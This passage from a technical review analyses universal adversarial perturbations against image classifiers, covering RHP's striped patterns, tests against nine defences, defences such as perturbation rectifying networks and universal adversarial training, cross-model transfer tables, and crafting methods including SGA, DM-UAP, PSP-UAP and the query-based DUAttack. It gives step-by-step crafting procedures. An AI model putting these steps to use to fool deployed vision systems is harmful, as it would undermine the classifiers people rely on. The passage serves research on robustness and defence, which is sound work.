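An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a method, shows how much of the attack comes from training. Li and colleagues crafted striped patterns in four ways, then tested them on an Inception-ResNet that had undergone ensemble adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed images crafted on several other models. The increases in its error rate were:

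| Method | Error-rate increase |
|---|---|
| Random stripes, with the sign for each region drawn at random | 14.0 points |
| Stripes optimised directly to raise the surrogate's loss | 19.4 points |
| Gradient transformer trained with random noise as its input | 19.3 points |
| RHP: gradient transformer trained with gradients as its input | 24.6 points |

Random stripes, which need no surrogate, training data or gradients, account for 57% of RHP's effect on this model, so more than half of that effect isn't evidence of transfer in the usual sense. The stripes also raised the error rate more than every established attack that Li and colleagues crafted on Inception-v3 and tested on this model with a budget of 16. The best of those attacks, an image-dependent one called DIM, raised it by 10.8 points, compared with 3.8 for GAP and 1.9 for UAP.

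Optimising the stripes directly adds about 5 points to the result from random stripes, and RHP adds another 5. Li and colleagues credit the second gain to a better starting point, since RHP, unlike the version trained on noise, begins with real gradients. This is plausible because the two versions are otherwise identical. But each method has only one result, on one defended model, and a 5-point difference between single training runs could partly be chance. Repeated runs, and tests of random stripes on the other eight defences in the paper, would make the comparison more convincing.

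The direction of the stripes matters little. Li and colleagues also divided the image into rows, a grid of blocks and slanted bands. These versions and the original one with columns were about equally effective, and all four did better than DIM. This suggests that the regularity of the pattern matters, rather than any match with the columns of the image.

The layouts did produce different wrong labels, although the attack was untargeted. The three most common wrong labels with the grid were quilt, shower curtain and container ship, classes whose images often contain grid-like patterns. Li and colleagues propose that RHP mainly disturbs the early layers of a network, which respond to edges and textures. Khrulkov and Oseledets made a similar conjecture about patterns from their singular-vector method. If so, stripes are effective because their sharp vertical edges strongly activate edge detectors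 at every height in the image.

To test the idea, Li and colleagues crafted perturbations on one vision task and tried them on another. The surrogate was DeepLab-v3+, a segmentation network, and the victim was Faster R-CNN, which draws boxes around objects and names them. The two networks have different designs and different outputs, but both have early layers that pick up edges. The measure was mean average precision, or mAP, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its detections are right:

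| Attack | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2 |
| FGSM | 43.1 |
| MIM | 41.6 |
| DIM | 36.2 |
| RHP | 31.6 |

RHP lowers the mAP the most, by 37.6 points, which is 4.6 more than DIM, even though it uses one pattern for all images and the other attacks compute a new perturbation for each. The result fits the early-layer explanation, but so does the success of the other three attacks. The comparison also leaves out random stripes, which, given the ablation, might have lowered the mAP considerably without any surrogate. The detector had no defence, so the experiment doesn't show how RHP affects defended models.

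### Nine defences

The paper's main experiment sets RHP against UAP, GAP and three image-dependent attacks. The first of these is FGSM. MIM repeats small FGSM steps and carries over some of the direction of earlier steps, as momentum, and DIM also varies the input image at each step so that the perturbation depends less on the surrogate's exact response. Li and colleagues crafted all the perturbations on Inception-v3 and measured the error-rate increase on 5,000 ImageNet images. With a budget of 16, the three universal perturbations had these results, in percentage points:

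| Defence | How it works | Clean error | UAP | GAP | RHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM | Rebuilds the image as a smoother version before classifying it | 37.4% | 4.78 | 18.5 | about 33 |
| HGD | Removes noise with a network trained to restore the classifier's high-level features | 18.6% | 1.94 | 1.34 | 26.8 |
| R&P | Resizes and pads the image at random | 19.9% | 2.42 | 3.52 | 23.3 |
| Inc-ens3 | Inception-v3 trained on perturbed images from an ensemble of three models | 25.0% | 1.00 | 5.48 | 32.5 |
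| Inc-ens4 | The same with an ensemble of four models | 24.5% | 1.80 | 4.14 | 31.6 |
| IncRes-ens | Inception-ResNet trained in the same way | 21.3% | 1.88 | 3.76 | 24.6 |
| PGD | Trains on strong iterative attacks against the model itself | 40.9% | 0.04 | 1.28 | 2.40 |
| ALP | Adversarial training that also pulls the scores for clean and perturbed images together | 48.6% | 7.98 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| FD | Adversarial training of a network with layers that denoise its internal features | 35.1% | −0.1 | 0.56 | 2.38 |

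The RHP figure for TVM follows from the 21.6-point average that Li and colleagues report across all nine defences. The averages for UAP and GAP are 2.4 and 6.0 points. HGD and R&P came first and second in a 2017 defence competition, and FD won one in 2018, so these three were strong defences at the time.

RHP was an advance against the first six defences, raising the error rate by an average of 28.6 percentage points. On HGD it raised the error rate from 18.6% to 45.4%, while UAP and GAP had almost no effect.

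In the last three rows, the error rate rose by only 7.5 points on average. On the model trained with PGD attacks, RHP caused 120 additional errors in 5,000 images, compared with 95 for a single FGSM step. On ALP, RHP raised the error rate by 17.8 points and FGSM by 17.0, so the striped pattern contributed little there. The claim that RHP defeats state-of-the-art defences is therefore true of input transformations, denoisers and ensemble training at this budget, but not of the strongest adversarial training.

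The contrast comes from how the defences are trained. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a universal attack is a more restricted version of an image-dependent one. A model that keeps its label under every change within a budget also keeps it under any fixed pattern within that budget, including a striped one. PGD training aims for this robustness. HGD and ensemble training learn from particular perturbations, so a pattern that looks unlike those can get past them. Li and colleagues note that some defences can be understood as denoising and that RHP looks less like noise than other perturbations, but they left this explanation for future work.

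At a budget of 32, RHP also has a large effect on the last three defences. The error-rate increases for five of the nine were:

| Defence | FGSM | DIM | UAP | GAP | RHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 20.7 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 37.9 | 57.5 |
| IncRes-ens | 13.3 | 19.6 | 5.60 | 22.5 | 57.0 |
| PGD | 12.8 | 7.70 | 1.04 | 10.2 | 25.8 |
| ALP | 32.3 | 24.7 | 11.5 | 30.0 | 39.4 |
| FD | 13.3 | 8.22 | 0.40 | 11.1 | 24.5 |

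RHP raises the PGD-trained model's error rate by 2.40 percentage points at a budget of 16 and by 25.8 points at 32. The model already misclassifies 40.9% of clean images, so its total error at 32 is 66.7%. RHP's effect is about twice that of the next best attack on both PGD and FD. Other attacks also gain a lot from the larger budget. GAP's effect on HGD rises from 1.34 points to 37.9, so HGD's resistance to GAP at 16 doesn't hold at 32.

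These perturbations are large. Neighbouring stripes can have opposite signs, so at a budget of 32 they can differ by 64 units, a quarter of the brightness scale. Li and colleagues describe their perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but regular stripes of this strength are probably easy to see in smooth areas such as sky. RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended models, uses a budget of only 4/255 for ImageNet, according to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). Transfer tests usually allow more. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which still includes HGD and an adversarially trained model among its defences, uses 16/255. RHP's results at 16 are therefore more relevant than those at 32, which mostly show how large a perturbation must be before adversarial training stops protecting a model.

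RHP may outperform UAP partly because its perturbations are larger. Taking the sign moves every colour value by the full budget, whereas UAP often leaves values well below the limit. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) reports that UAP patterns made with an L-infinity budget of 10 had an average L2 norm of about 2,400 for GoogLeNet and 2,850 for CaffeNet. That is roughly 60 to 75% of the maximum for images of their size, which is about 3,900. Size can't explain RHP's lead over GAP, which also tends to use the full budget at each pixel.

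The choice of surrogate affects the comparison with image-dependent attacks. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other surrogates, and at a budget of 16 the average increases over the nine defences come to:

| Surrogate | DIM | RHP |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 12.0 | 21.6 |
| Inception-v4 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 17.3 | 22.5 |

When DIM uses its best surrogate, RHP's lead falls from 9.6 points to about 5. RHP then leads by only 3.2 points on HGD (26.9 against 23.7), and DIM is slightly ahead on the PGD-trained model. RHP's own results hardly depend on the surrogate, which helps an attacker who doesn't know which one to choose. This also fits the ablation, because a pattern whose shape accounts for much of its effect should need little information from any particular model.

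All of these attacks were untargeted. Li and colleagues expect RHP to work as a targeted attack too, but did not test this. The nine victims were all defended classifiers.

### Defences built for universal perturbations

None of the nine defences was designed to counter universal perturbations, although two such defences already existed when Li and colleagues published their results. One is meant to remove the perturbation from the image, and the other trains the classifier to be robust to it.

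Akhtar and colleagues put a perturbation rectifying network (PRN) in front of the classifier. The PRN takes an image and outputs a corrected image of the same size. During training, the classifier stays frozen, and the PRN learns to correct images so that the classifier gives each one the same label it gave the clean original. About half of the training images carry a universal perturbation and the rest are clean, so the PRN also learns to leave clean images alone.

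Training a PRN takes many patterns, and the UAP algorithm is too slow to supply them. For each classifier and norm, Akhtar and colleagues made 20 training patterns with UAP and added synthetic ones to reach 250. To make a synthetic pattern under the L-infinity budget, they started at zero and repeatedly added a randomly chosen real pattern, scaled by a random positive factor. They stopped when the largest value reached the budget and kept the result if its L2 norm was at least the average for the real patterns. The synthetic patterns fooled the classifiers somewhat less often than the real ones but still reasonably often, which supports the finding of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that effective patterns share a subspace.

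The correction can slightly harm clean images, so a separate detector determines whether to use it. The detector subtracts the PRN's output from the PRN's input to isolate what the PRN removed, then converts this difference into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform. A support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, checks whether those frequencies look like a perturbation. The image classifier receives the corrected image if they do and the original otherwise.

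In the tests, half of 10,000 unseen images carried one of five unseen patterns. The "defence rate" is the classifier's accuracy on this mixture, with the defence in place, divided by its accuracy when all the images are clean. Under an L-infinity budget of 10, the defence rate was 96.4% for GoogLeNet, 95.2% for CaffeNet and 92.2% for VGG-F. The highest rate in the paper was 97.5%, for GoogLeNet against L2 patterns.

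These percentages are inflated because half the images were clean. The paper's other figures imply that an undefended GoogLeNet would score roughly 60% on the same measure. If the defence does not reduce accuracy on clean images, a rate of 96.4% means the classifier keeps about 93% of its accuracy when images are perturbed, which is still a strong result.

The rates were lower when the patterns came from a different network. A PRN trained on GoogLeNet's L-infinity patterns had a defence rate of only 73.8% on patterns crafted for CaffeNet, which is closer to having no defence than to the 95.2% of a PRN trained for CaffeNet. Akhtar and colleagues consider this good generalisation, especially between similar networks, and some pairs support this view. For example, a PRN trained on VGG-F's patterns had a rate of 93.5% on CaffeNet's. But the UAP algorithm produced all the test patterns and all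 the real training patterns. Stripes would differ from the training patterns much more than another network's UAP patterns do.

A more basic weakness is that the defence depends on secrecy. The PRN and the classifier form one differentiable network, so an attacker who has both can compute gradients through them and craft a new pattern. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend keeping the PRN secret, adding that stronger perturbations would be easier for the detector to catch. Shafahi and colleagues note that attackers who knew about similar cleaning defences have easily bypassed them, at least with image-dependent attacks. The high defence rates therefore apply only to attackers who don't account for the PRN.

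Universal adversarial training, described earlier, doesn't rely on secrecy: Shafahi and colleagues tested it with new patterns crafted against the finished network. They also compared it with other kinds of training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| On image-dependent FGSM attacks | 91.4% | 51.0% |
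| On image-dependent PGD attacks | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| On a universal perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% |

PGD training also defended well against universal perturbations, which lowered the PGD-trained model's accuracy by only about a point. But it reduced clean accuracy much more than universal training did and took about four times as much computation. Universal training can also help against image-dependent attacks. Shafahi and colleagues report that models trained with a strong update rule for the shared perturbation became robust to white-box PGD attacks that took 20 steps for each image.

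Universal training takes less compute, which matters more on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues argue that nobody could then train an ImageNet model to withstand image-dependent attacks at a perturbation budget of 10, which is common for universal perturbations. Under a universal attack, a ResNet-101 with universal training was 74.4% accurate, compared with 7.2% for a normally trained one. In 2021, *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* still called the method the state of the art.

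It is hard to predict how RHP would do against this defence. The network is meant to resist any pattern within a budget of 10, including stripes, but it trains only on the patterns that gradient ascent finds. RHP's published results also use budgets of 16 and 32, which are larger than the budget used in training. A fair test would train the network at a budget of 16 and then attack it with random stripes, RHP and a new pattern crafted on the network itself.

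### Evidence from 2025

Later work has compared several defences against universal perturbations, though not these two. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) studied targeted white-box attacks. They converted a layer's outputs into probabilities p_k and computed the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is low when a few neurons dominate. In deep layers, images with a targeted universal perturbation had abnormally low entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' account, in which the perturbation acts as the signal and the image as noise.

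The defence Democratic Training fine-tunes an existing network with at most 5% of its training data. It alters clean images in small steps to lower the entropy of a deep layer, then trains the network to classify both the original and altered images correctly. It doesn't generate universal perturbations, so it takes less time and isn't fitted to one attack.

With a budget of 10, Sun and colleagues report these averages over six or seven networks:

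| Defence | Targeted success rate | Accuracy on perturbed images | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 12.6% | none |
| Fine-tuning on ten ready-made patterns | 22.3% | 47.6% | none |
| Fine-tuning on untargeted PGD attacks | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 points |
| TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |
| Selective feature regeneration, which repairs features inside the network | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 points |
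| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 points |

Democratic Training best balances accuracy on clean and perturbed images, but TRADES leaves the networks more accurate on perturbed ones. The claim that Democratic Training is more effective than adversarial training therefore depends on how much clean accuracy a defender will give up. Fine-tuning on ready-made patterns is essentially the defence that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried in their original paper. It again gives only partial protection, even though the defender in this test knew the attacker's target class.

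Sun and colleagues also attacked the repaired networks with new patterns crafted after the repair. The attack by Zhang and colleagues had an average targeted success rate of 23.6%, down from 81.3% before the repair but far above the 2.8% for old patterns. On one network it reached 40.9%. GAP's success rate on the repaired ResNet-50 was only 1.1%. The difference between old and new patterns is a reason for caution about the PRN's results, which come only from patterns crafted without the PRN in place.

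The defence works less well against untargeted patterns, the kind that RHP produces. It lowered the average fooling rate from 90.7% to 30.0%, but VGG-19's label still changed on 55.9% of images. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because entropy didn't clearly separate images perturbed by untargeted patterns from clean ones. Another of their experiments suggests that low entropy may be a side effect of the attack rather than the reason it works. Patterns crafted to keep the entropy of ResNet-50's deep layer near its normal level (7.07, against 7.1 for clean images) still had a targeted success rate of 75.9% on the unrepaired network. They had almost no success on the repaired one, so the defence does more than correct the entropy.

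Two other papers tested adversarially trained models against universal perturbations that the models had not seen in training. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, that were adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. It describes adversarial training as an established defence against universal perturbations, but found these versions still vulnerable to L2 perturbations and to adversarial patches, which change a small area of the image without a tight limit on each value. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tried a targeted universal attack on a defended ImageNet model with 78.0% clean accuracy. The attack made the model give the attacker's chosen label to 5.9% of images, compared with 2.6% for the best of four earlier attacks.

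## Black-box tests: transfer to models the attacker has not seen

Most black-box tests of universal perturbations use ordinary classifiers rather than defended ones. The attacker crafts a pattern on one network, and the test measures how often it changes the labels that other networks assign. Universal perturbations suit this kind of attack because nearly all the computation is done beforehand. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that attacking a new image takes only an addition, with no gradient or optimisation. Image-dependent transfer attacks also avoid querying the victim model, but they have to compute gradients on the surrogate for every image.

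Even a slow crafting method can therefore take little time per image attacked. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) introduced DM-UAP, which takes about 2 hours and 21 minutes to craft a pattern on VGG-16, or less than 9 milliseconds per image if the pattern is used on a million images. The attacker can also give the finished pattern to people who have no surrogate model. But a transfer attack gets no feedback from the victim model during crafting, so the attacker has to guess from results on other models how well the pattern will work.

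### Reading a cross-model table

Researchers usually report transfer in a table with one row for each network they crafted a pattern on and one column for each network they tested it on. These are the fooling rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured for UAP on the ImageNet validation images, with an L-infinity budget of 10:

| Crafted on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
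|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | **78.3%** | 73.1% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | **77.8%** | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | **84.0%** | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | **78.9%** | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | **93.3%** | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | **93.7%** |

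The bold cells on the diagonal are the white-box results reported earlier, where the surrogate and the victim are the same network. The other 30 cells are black-box results. The fooling rates average 84.3% in the white-box cells and 52.3% in the black-box cells, so a typical pattern still changes about half of the labels on a network it was not crafted on. The lowest rate is 39.2%, for the GoogLeNet pattern on VGG-16. The VGG-19 pattern has a rate of at least 53.6% on every other network, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that this pattern is likely to fool an unknown network.

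A pattern's white-box success rate is a poor predictor of how well it transfers. The VGG-F pattern has the highest white-box rate but averages only 50.4% on the other five networks. The patterns from VGG-16 and VGG-19 have the lowest white-box rates but the highest black-box averages, at 62.4% and 61.3%.

Transfer is strongest between similar networks. The four highest black-box rates, all above 71%, come from transfer in both directions between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth, and between VGG-F and CaffeNet. Despite its name, VGG-F is a shallow network much closer to CaffeNet than to VGG-16. Without these four rates, the black-box average falls to 49.1%.

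The table has no random-noise baseline, so it doesn't show how much of each rate comes from crafting the perturbation. The closest figure is 10%, for random noise with an L2 norm of 2,000 on CaffeNet. Noise that used the full L-infinity budget would have nearly twice that norm and might do somewhat better, but rates of 40% or more are probably still well above what noise alone would produce.

### GAP's table and the direction of transfer

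Poursaeed and colleagues tested transfer for GAP on three networks, with an L2 budget of 2,000:

| Crafted on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | **93.9%** | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | **94.9%** | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | **79.5%** |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 together | **90.5%** | **90.1%** | 54.1% |

For the last row, Poursaeed and colleagues trained the generator on a weighted sum of the fooling losses for both VGG networks, so only the ResNet-152 figure in that row is a black-box result. They expected joint training to improve transfer because the generator is trained against more models. It did, but by only 1.9 points over training on VGG-16 alone, possibly because the two VGG networks are so similar that they share most of their weaknesses.

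In a later experiment, Liu and colleagues paired two less similar networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. They used SGA, their gradient-aggregation method, to craft patterns on both networks together, under an L-infinity budget of 10. The fooling rate on GoogLeNet was 66.2%, compared with 53.7% for a pattern crafted on VGG-16 alone. Compared with the same VGG-16 pattern, the rate was only 2.3 points higher on ResNet-152 and was 4.5 points lower on VGG-19, so adding a different surrogate can weaken a pattern against target models that closely resemble the first surrogate.

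In GAP's table, patterns made on VGG-16 have a 52.2% fooling rate on ResNet-152, compared with 31.9% in the reverse direction. The difference has to come from how general each pattern is or how sensitive each victim is, because the similarity between two networks is the same in both directions. The ResNet-152 pattern is weaker on its own network, which explains part of the gap. It also transfers less well, keeping 40% of its white-box rate on VGG-16, while the VGG-16 pattern keeps 56% of its rate on ResNet-152.

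Results conflict on whether VGG networks make better surrogates than deeper ones. UAP's original results also favoured VGG, with the VGG-16 pattern fooling ResNet-152 on 63.4% of images and the ResNet-152 pattern fooling VGG-16 on 47.0%. But when Liu and colleagues reran UAP and GAP in 2023, both methods transferred better from ResNet-152 to VGG-16. GAP's fooling rate was 64.4% in that direction and 29.5% in the other, and UAP's rates were 64.0% and 29.4%. The DM-UAP paper also found better transfer from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 for both methods.

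For UAP, the perturbation budget can't be the cause, because all of these experiments used an L-infinity budget of 10. The networks may have had the same designs but different trained weights and image preparation. ResNet-152 is nearly always the hardest network to fool in both later experiments, whereas the two VGG networks are the hardest in the original UAP table. The 
direction in which perturbations transfer better between two designs therefore doesn't depend only on the designs.

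### UAP and GAP under one protocol

The original results for UAP and GAP can't be compared directly, because one uses an L-infinity budget and the other an L2 budget. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, using 10,000 images to craft the perturbations and an L-infinity budget of 10. Their averages include the white-box result in each row. Without those results, the average fooling rate over the 20 black-box pairs is 41.9% for UAP and 50.7% for GAP. GAP does better on every pair except the transfer from VGG-16 to AlexNet, where UAP reaches 33.4% and GAP 22.3%.

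GAP transfers better in this comparison, but the size of its lead is less certain. Twelve of the 20 pairs also appear in the original UAP table. On these, the original UAP patterns averaged 53.8%, the new UAP patterns 47.0% and the new GAP patterns 56.0%. GAP's lead is therefore 9 points over the new UAP patterns but only about 2 over the original ones, although some of that difference could come from using different copies of the networks.

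GAP's patterns also tend to have a larger L2 norm than UAP's under the same L-infinity budget, which may explain part of GAP's advantage. Comparing the patterns at the same L2 norm as well would show how much of that advantage comes from a better direction rather than a larger size.

### SGA: searching with small batches

Newer methods transfer better than UAP or GAP. The table below gives their average fooling rates over the same 20 black-box pairs. The first column of results comes from Liu and colleagues, and the other two come from the DM-UAP paper. Mini-batch ascent and AT-UAP are direct methods from the earlier comparison with GAP.

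| Method | SGA paper, 10,000 images | DM-UAP paper, 10,000 images | DM-UAP paper, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAP | 41.9% | 39.8% | 19.8% |
| GAP | 50.7% | 52.3% | 36.3% |
| Mini-batch ascent | 56.1% | 56.1% | 32.2% |
| AT-UAP | not tested | 57.7% | 48.7% |
| SGA | 62.0% | 61.2% | 47.8% |
| DM-UAP | not tested | 64.3% | 59.4% |

With 10,000 images, both papers rank the four methods they share in the same order and by similar margins. (For UAP, the SGA paper is the better guide. Its white-box rates are close to the published ones, while UAP reached only 55.0% on GoogLeNet in the DM-UAP paper, against a published 78.9%.)

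SGA is short for stochastic gradient aggregation. On VGG-16, one update works as follows:

1. Take a large batch of 250 images and make a temporary copy of the current pattern.
2. Draw 10 images from the batch, compute the gradient at the temporary pattern, and add this gradient to a running total.
3. Move the temporary pattern one signed step along the gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 gradients in the total.
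5. Discard the temporary pattern, and move the real pattern one signed step in the direction of the total.

Twenty passes through 10,000 images give only 800 updates of the real pattern, each based on 100 gradients. The temporary pattern moves ahead of the real one as these gradients are computed, so their sum reflects the loss surface along a path rather than at a single point.

This could help transfer if it leads to a broad peak in the loss instead of a narrow one. Suppose the victim's loss surface looks like the surrogate's but is shifted slightly. A perturbation at the top of a narrow peak on the surrogate then falls on a slope or in a valley of the victim's surface, while one in the middle of a broad peak still gives a high loss. Liu and colleagues took the idea from research on training neural networks, where small batches tend to find flatter solutions.

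SGA also computes many more gradients than mini-batch ascent, which might explain its lead. To check this, Liu and colleagues tested a version that computes the same number of gradients as SGA but keeps the final temporary pattern instead of discarding it. That version did considerably worse, so the aggregation itself seems to matter. SGA also raised the white-box rate on VGG-16 from 93.5% to 98.0%, so the improvement is not specific to transfer.

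### DM-UAP: varying the surrogate

A pattern crafted on one surrogate may exploit details of that network's weights that no other network shares. The DM-UAP paper tries to prevent this by changing the weights slightly throughout crafting. If f_θ is the surrogate with weights θ, the attacker looks for the pattern v that solves

maximise (1/n) Σ_i L(f_{θ*_i}(x*_i + v), y_i) subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ,

where θ*_i and x*_i are the weights and image that make the loss for label y_i as small as possible, within a distance ρ of the original weights and r of the original image. The attacker thus wants a pattern that succeeds even when both the model and the image have moved in the direction that makes the right answer easiest.

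Finding a separate set of weights for every image would take too much memory, so the algorithm uses one altered model per batch. For each batch of 125 clean images, it adjusts the surrogate's weights to the images in 10 steps, then changes the images in 10 more steps to make them easier for the altered model. It updates the pattern against the altered model and images, then restores the original weights before moving to the next batch. The limits on how far the weights and images can move start small and grow with each pass, which gave better results than using the full limits from the start.

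The order of these steps matters. Adjusting the images before the weights sometimes gave worse results than adjusting neither, and alternating between the two steps always did. According to the paper, this happens because a model fitted to artificially altered images loses its fit to real ones.

DM-UAP's black-box average is about 3 points above SGA's with 10,000 images and 11.5 points above it with 500. This suggests that varying the model partly makes up for a lack of varied images. The 3-point lead is less certain, because the paper reports one figure per pair without a measure of variation between runs. DM-UAP takes 1.6 times as long as SGA on VGG-16 and five times as long as mini-batch ascent.

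The altered surrogates are still very similar to the original network. By default, the weights move by at most 1 in total L2 distance, so each of VGG-16's roughly 138 million weights moves by less than 0.0001 on average. The pattern therefore has to work on many slightly altered versions of one network, which is a much weaker requirement than working on a different architecture.

### Crafting without photographs

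UAP, GAP, SGA and DM-UAP all use photographs that resemble the victim's training data. Data-free methods craft the pattern using only a surrogate model and artificial images. *TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) crafts its pattern with Gaussian noise and jigsaw-like images, starting with simple images and moving to more complex ones. Its loss uses the outputs of the convolutional layers, which extract the features, instead of class labels.

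Let C_i⁺ be the positive outputs of layer i and C_i⁻ the negative ones. The method solves

maximise Σ_{i≤a} log ‖C_i⁺‖₂ − α Σ_{i≤b} log ‖C_i⁻‖₂.

The first sum makes positive outputs larger, and the second brings negative outputs closer to zero. These networks often then apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. An output that rises from −0.1 to 0.1 therefore begins to affect later layers, and the first sum can then increase it further. With ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet as surrogates, adding the second sum raised fooling rates by about 8 to 18 points.

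The numbers a and b exclude deep layers from the sums. For ResNet-152, TRM-UAP uses only the first 30% of the layers in the first sum and the first 20% in the second. Liu, Feng and colleagues chose early layers because the features in those layers are similar across networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets used the same reasoning for their singular-vector method.

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, replaced the artificial images with pieces of the pattern itself. They had noticed that a classifier gives different labels to different parts of a universal perturbation. It labelled one unfinished pattern "safe" as a whole, but crops of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method, PSP-UAP, adds the current pattern to noise, cuts ten random regions out of the result, enlarges each to full size and uses them as the images to attack.

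PSP-UAP also adds the pattern to each crop and rotates, rescales or shuffles the result before computing the loss. Image-dependent transfer attacks such as DIM use similar transformations. Lee and colleagues found that these transformations lowered fooling rates when applied to plain noise in TRM-UAP and an older data-free method, but raised them when applied to crops of the pattern. The transformations therefore seem to help only when the images have some recognisable content.

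The method is also meant to give more weight to crops that the current pattern barely affects. But the printed formula puts the weight w inside a logarithm, log(w · ‖A‖), where A is a layer's activations. This equals log w + log ‖A‖, so a fixed weight would not change the gradient. Weighting improved results in most of the paper's tests, so the code probably applies it differently.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with data-free and data-dependent attacks on the same five networks, with an L-infinity budget of 10. Averaged over the 20 black-box pairs, the fooling rates were:

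| Method | Photographs used for crafting | Black-box fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| AT-UAP, data-free version | none | 59.3% |
| TRM-UAP | none | 60.0% |
| AT-UAP | 10,000 | 60.4% |
| SGA with momentum | 10,000 | 63.9% |
| PSP-UAP | none | 70.4% |

PSP-UAP, which uses no photographs, thus has the highest black-box average, although SGA has higher white-box rates on all five networks. PSP-UAP beats SGA on 14 of the 20 pairs, by as much as 25 points with VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target, but loses on three of the four pairs with GoogLeNet as the surrogate. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences, since the standard deviation over five runs was below 1.5 points for each pair. DM-UAP's average of 64.3% comes from a separate experiment with the same five designs and budget.

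A perturbation can fool an unseen model more often than the white-box model it was crafted on. PSP-UAP patterns crafted on ResNet-152 fooled that network on 85.7% of images, VGG-16 on 88.6% and VGG-19 on 87.4%. The patterns are optimized to disturb the surrogate's features rather than to make it predict wrong labels, so another network may be more vulnerable to them.

Lee and colleagues' method is "data-free" in that it crafts perturbations without data. But they used 1,000 images from ImageNet's training set to choose the settings for the transformations and the number of crops, according to their supplement. Their tuning plots also include fooling rates on the networks that later served as victims, and an attacker who can't query those networks couldn't measure these rates. The tuning probably had only a small effect, because the results changed little across most of the settings they tried.

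### Newer networks as victims

The five networks in these comparisons date from 2012 to 2015. On four others, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3 and Inception-v3, the black-box averages that Lee and colleagues report come to 56.1% for PSP-UAP and 45.0% for TRM-UAP. Their supplement adds two more recent designs, ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and DeiT3, a vision transformer. PSP-UAP's fooling rates there were much less even:

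| Crafted on | Tested on ConvNeXt-B | Tested on DeiT3 | Average on the five older networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | **86.6%** | 13.9% | 59.5% |
| DeiT3 | 20.0% | **9.5%** | 43.1% |

A pattern that changes 86.6% of ConvNeXt-B's labels changes only 13.9% of DeiT3's. In the white-box test, a pattern crafted on DeiT3 changes only 9.5% of that model's labels, so the crafting itself failed there. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because their loss was designed for convolutional networks.

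The same failed pattern still changed 43.1% of labels on the older networks. These networks may be sensitive to many kinds of structured noise, including patterns that exploit little in the surrogate. The results with random stripes in the RHP experiments also suggest this. A fooling rate of 40% on VGG-16 or AlexNet is therefore weak evidence that a pattern exploits a weakness common to networks in general.

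The DM-UAP paper also used transformers as surrogates, but only convolutional networks as victims. Its patterns had an average fooling rate of 54.6% when crafted on ViT-B and 39.5% when crafted on DeiT-B. These results show that transformers can serve as surrogates for attacks on convolutional networks, but not that transformers are vulnerable themselves. Lee and colleagues describe limited transfer to transformers as a problem for both data-free and data-dependent universal perturbations, though their own results cover only data-free ones.

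### Crafting by querying the victim

An attacker can also craft a universal perturbation without a surrogate, by querying the victim. This is still a black-box attack, but the attacker needs a different kind of access. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, introduced a method called DUAttack that sees only the victim's top label for each query. It starts with an empty pattern and repeats these steps:

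1. Choose one pixel in each column along a diagonal line, at a random position, in one colour channel.
2. Make two new versions of the pattern, one with these pixels raised and one with them lowered. Both changes also include part of the earlier changes, as momentum.
3. Rescale each version to the permitted size.
4. Add each version to a small set of images, query the victim, and count how many labels change.
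5. Keep the version that changes more labels.

Choosing pixels diagonally gives the pattern a striped texture. Wu and colleagues wanted stripes because the early layers of convolutional networks respond strongly to them. Li and colleagues gave a similar explanation for RHP.

With 100 images in the set, each round takes 200 queries, so 1,000 rounds would take 200,000. A service can charge for these queries, limit them or notice the repeated images. But the attacker runs the search only once, because the finished pattern works on new images without more queries. An image-dependent query attack would have to search again for each image.

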